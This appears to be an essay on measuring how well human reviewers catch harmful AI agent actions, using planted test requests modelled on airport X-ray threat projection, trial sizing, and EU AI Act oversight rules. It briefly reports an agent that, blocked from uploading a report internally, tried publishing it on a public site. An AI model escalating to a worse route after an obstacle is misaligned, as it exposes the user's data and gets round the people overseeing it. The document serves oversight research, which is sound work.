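A planted test action is a harmless request, made to look harmful, that someone inserts to see whether the reviewer denies it. Airports have tested screeners this way for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes a US system that randomly added images of guns and other threats to X-rays of passengers' bags and recorded how screeners responded.

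When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fake item. A test of an agent's approval step could work similarly. The program would replace the text of a real, harmless request with that of a dangerous one, as Anthropic did in its experiment with paid testers. Nothing would run, whatever the reviewer answered. The program would then reveal the test and show the real request.

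Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined 1.2 million tests in which fake threats were projected into the X-ray images seen by 728 screeners at a European airport. Screeners who caught more of the fake threats also caught more of the real prohibited items that auditors tried to smuggle through. But they caught a smaller share of the real items, 79 percent. Planted tests can therefore show which reviewers or prompts do better while overstating how much real harm they would catch.

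Judging individual screeners reliably takes many tests. In the first half-year of the data, each screener needed 93 tests to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. By the last half-year, this had risen to 189, probably because most screeners were scoring near the maximum. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 for decisions that affect someone's job. Reaching that level took between 159 and 324 tests.

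The airport put fake threats in 2.9 percent of bags. At that rate, a programmer would have to answer about 3,400 prompts to see 100 planted actions. Planted actions are therefore much better for comparing prompt designs across many people than for ranking employees.

### Predictable tests and lost trust

Tests are less useful if people can recognise them. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found that about one in six test images projected into X-ray scans looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Poor alignment made threats easier to spot, but the overall effect was small. They estimate that without this effect, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8 percent instead of 11.7 percent.

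People might more easily notice that an agent's request is fake. A command to delete a folder that doesn't exist would look wrong to anyone who knows the project, and a spending request would look strange in the middle of a bug fix. Planted requests should use real file names and fit the task, and the company should replace them regularly so that people don't learn to recognize them.

The tests also affect how carefully people review. Airports use them partly to keep screeners alert, because people miss more threats when threats are rare. If a company plants tests in 3 percent of prompts, and only one real action in 1,000 is harmful, about 97 percent of the dangerous requests that people see will be tests. The measured catch rate then applies to reviewers who expect tests, and it may fall if the company stops testing.

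Reviewers may also stop taking real danger seriously. A reviewer who assumes that a suspicious request is a test will probably deny it, but may not ask why the agent proposed it. Buser and colleagues warn of a related mistake, in which screeners assume a bag is safe once the system displays a message that it contains no fake threat. When a reviewer denies a request that was not a test, the program should display a warning that the danger may be real.

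Secret tests could also make employees feel tricked, and fake requests make the agent look more reckless than it is. A company can reduce both problems by announcing that tests will happen, without saying when, and revealing each one afterwards. It should also avoid punishing people for a few misses, since a handful of tests is weak evidence about an individual. A company that sells an agent should probably test only customers who have agreed.

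### Counting wrongful denials

If a company measures only the share of planted harmful actions that people deny, a prompt that scares them into denying everything will look best. Each harmful action therefore needs a similar harmless one for comparison. For example, the company could pair a request to delete the customer database with a request to delete a temporary copy that the agent made an hour earlier.

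The test needs planted harmless requests that closely resemble the dangerous ones, because ordinary harmless requests can hide poor judgment. Someone who denies every command containing the word "delete" might catch most of the planted dangerous deletions and still approve nearly all routine commands, because few of those delete anything. Adding safe deletions would show that this person can't tell them from dangerous ones. Responses to the two kinds of planted request give the catch rate and the wrongful denial rate, which are used to calculate d' (sensitivity) and c (response bias).

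The company still needs to examine ordinary denials to find out how much work the prompt disrupts. It could take a random sample and ask someone who doesn't know the reviewer's answer to judge whether each request was harmful. Denying a harmless action can still be correct, because the user may have changed the plan. Similarly, Buser and colleagues could not count screeners' rejections of bags without a fake threat as false alarms, because many of those bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids.

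Some airport systems show screeners an entire prepared image instead of adding a threat to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The prepared images can include harmless bags, which makes it possible to measure false alarms.

### Assigning prompts at random

Planted actions measure how people respond to a prompt, but they can't show that a new prompt caused an improvement. If a company introduces the prompt for everyone in March and the catch rate rises in April, the cause could be a training course, a news story about a deleted database, or a change in the agent. Letting people choose their prompt doesn't solve this, because careful people may choose the stricter one.

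Random assignment makes the groups similar on average before the trial begins. Assigning people rather than individual prompts usually makes sense, because one prompt can affect how someone judges the next. If colleagues share permission settings, the company should assign whole teams.

A company can also compare a prompt with no prompt, which is the most direct test of whether the prompt helps. This is reasonable for reversible actions, such as edits to files with a protected backup. It would be reckless for large payments or for deleting the only copy of a database, so in those cases the company should compare two safeguards instead.

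Even a gradual rollout can provide good evidence if the teams that go first are chosen at random. Thousands of hospitals had adopted the surgical checklist by 2014. Urbach and colleagues noted that year that no randomised trial had shown it to be effective, although hospitals could have run one.

### How many people does a trial need?

Anthropic's testers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. Suppose a company hopes that a new prompt will raise this to 25 percent. It divides people into two equal groups and shows each person one planted harmful action. The usual formula for the number needed in each group is

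n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5 percent level, which means that a prompt with no effect would appear to have one in 5 percent of trials. The 0.84 gives the trial 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With p₁ = 0.136 and p₂ = 0.25,

n = 7.84 × (0.1175 + 0.1875) / 0.0130 ≈ 184

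So the company needs about 185 people per group, or 370 in total. If the new prompt raises the catch rate to only 20 percent, the company needs about 530 per group.

Now suppose the company plants no harmful actions and waits for real ones. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the old prompt lets through 0.864 harmful actions per 1,000 actions and the new one 0.75. The same formula applies, but the difference is now only 0.114 per 1,000 actions.

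| What the company counts | Old prompt → new prompt | Needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Planted harmful actions denied | 13.6% → 25% | 185 people, one action each |
| Harmless requests denied | 3% → 5% | 1,500 requests |
| Harmful actions let through, if 1 in 100 is harmful | 0.864% → 0.75% | 97,000 actions |
| Harmful actions let through, if 1 in 1,000 is harmful | 0.0864% → 0.075% | 970,000 actions |

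Even these large numbers are too low if the company misses some of the harmful actions that get through, or if the actions aren't independent, as when one careless person approves many of them.

Showing each person more than one planted action reduces the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because one person's answers tend to be similar. If each person sees ten, and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, the ten answers carry about as much information as 3.6 answers from different people. The company would then need about 52 people per group, rather than the 19 it would need if the answers were independent. Ten tests in a short period would also make people unusually alert.

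### Following the harm and the workarounds

A higher catch rate is valuable only if it reduces harm, so the company should also count restored backups, leaked passwords, mistaken payments and hours spent on repairs. A trial of a few hundred people will rarely be large enough to detect a change in these counts, but it might reveal a serious new problem, such as the delayed treatment that ended the hospital alert trial.

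The company also has to check what the agent does after a denial. In one case that Anthropic describes, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The automated reviewer blocked the second attempt, but the case shows that an agent can respond to an obstacle by trying something worse. Searching the log only for the denied command would miss this, so the company should look for any action with the same effect, such as sending the report outside the company or deleting the file.

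With these figures, a company can estimate the effect on real harm without waiting for a million actions. Suppose its agents take 100,000 actions a month, of which 100 are harmful. If the new prompt raises the catch rate from 13.6 to 25 percent, people would catch about 11 more harmful actions a month. If a fifth of those would have been undone anyway or would still happen by another route, the prompt prevents about nine lasting harms a month. This estimate assumes that people catch real harmful actions as often as planted ones, and the airport results suggest that they may catch them less often.

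People can avoid a prompt too. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of Claude Code users have used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. At Gusto, a payroll software company, permission fatigue was pushing engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

A stricter prompt can therefore catch a larger share of harmful actions in the sessions where it appears and still stop no more of them overall. Suppose the old prompt catches 13.6 percent of harmful actions in the sessions where it appears, and a quarter of all harmful actions happen in sessions without prompts. The old prompt then stops about 10 percent of the total. The new prompt catches 25 percent, but people find it so annoying that 60 percent of harmful actions now happen without a prompt, so it also stops 10 percent of the total.

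To tell whether an approval step changes outcomes, a company has to count everyone it assigned to each prompt, including people who switched it off, and treat a harmful action that nobody reviewed as a miss. If a quarter of the people in each group never see the prompt, the trial needs about 262 people per group instead of 185. The company should also record new standing rules, the use of other tools and how often agents combine several commands in one script.

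### Deciding on the analysis in advance

A trial like this produces many results, and some will seem to show an effect by chance. The two Twitter advertising studies by Roozenbeek and colleagues show how easily this can happen. Few of the people they targeted could have seen the video about emotional manipulation, so any real effect on the group averages would have been tiny.

After a planned analysis found no meaningful change, researchers compared the emotions in retweets by people sent the video and people sent an unrelated one, before and after the campaign began, over several time windows. Over the whole period, most of the emotions measured showed a significant difference. This was very unlikely to be a real effect, since earlier research had found that the video's effect fades within 48 hours. With 24 hours on each side of the start, some differences were significant but inconsistent,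 and retweets expressing the emotions the video warned about did not change. Shorter windows changed the size and direction of the results, and with one hour on each side, almost all the effects disappeared.

In a second statistical analysis, people who were sent the video retweeted slightly more anger and sadness, which contradicted both the researchers' prediction and the result of the first analysis. Someone could have reported a significant result to support either the claim that the video worked or the claim that it backfired.

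A company testing approval prompts faces the same choices. It could count harm within an hour, a day or a month, include or exclude people who turned the prompt off, and look at deletions, leaks, payments or all three. If it ran 20 independent comparisons of two equally good prompts, the chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference at the 5 percent level would be 64 percent.

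Roozenbeek and colleagues recommend choosing the analysis before collecting data, including how long the effect should last, and then following the plan. For the trial above, the company might choose the catch rate on planted actions as the main outcome, set a limit on the acceptable rise in wrongful denials, and fix the number of people and the end date. It can still explore the rest of the data, but should treat anything it finds as an idea for the next trial.

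### Laws that require human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

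These rules cover approval prompts only in high-risk uses, such as hiring, grading exams and assessing people's creditworthiness. They would normally apply to an agent that rejects job applicants, but usually not to one that fixes bugs.

The rules also do not apply yet. They were due to apply to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including those examples, from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the new dates are December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I, which covers AI in products such as medical devices and machinery. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles.

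Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, so a company could give its reviewers training and a stop button without knowing whether they would stop anything. Buser and colleagues note that EU aviation rules, by contrast, require additional training for screeners whose catch rate on projected threats falls below a threshold.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green examined 41 policies and concluded that they rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people can't do well. A government agency can then defend a flawed system by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, even though the requirement hasn't made the system safer. The overseer may also take the blame for errors that the agency or the developer should have prevented.

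Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and then to provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public should be able to review both before the agency adopts the system.

The AI Act arguably requires more than a person's signature. People must be able to oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could interpret this as requiring evidence. But nobody yet knows how strictly regulators will interpret that word, and telling reviewers about over-reliance may not reduce it.

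Human oversight has purposes besides catching errors. A rejected job applicant may want to explain their case to someone who can reverse the decision. That is a good reason to provide appeals, where the reviewer has time and new information, but a weaker reason to rely on someone who approves hundreds of recommendations a day.

A third objection is that demanding proof in advance could keep a useful system out of use while people make worse decisions without it. This has some merit when the existing process is bad, but a trial with planted errors could provide much of the evidence in weeks. Regulators could require companies to publish catch rates and wrongful denial rates from such trials. They would also have to check the test cases, because a company that wanted a good score could plant only obvious errors.
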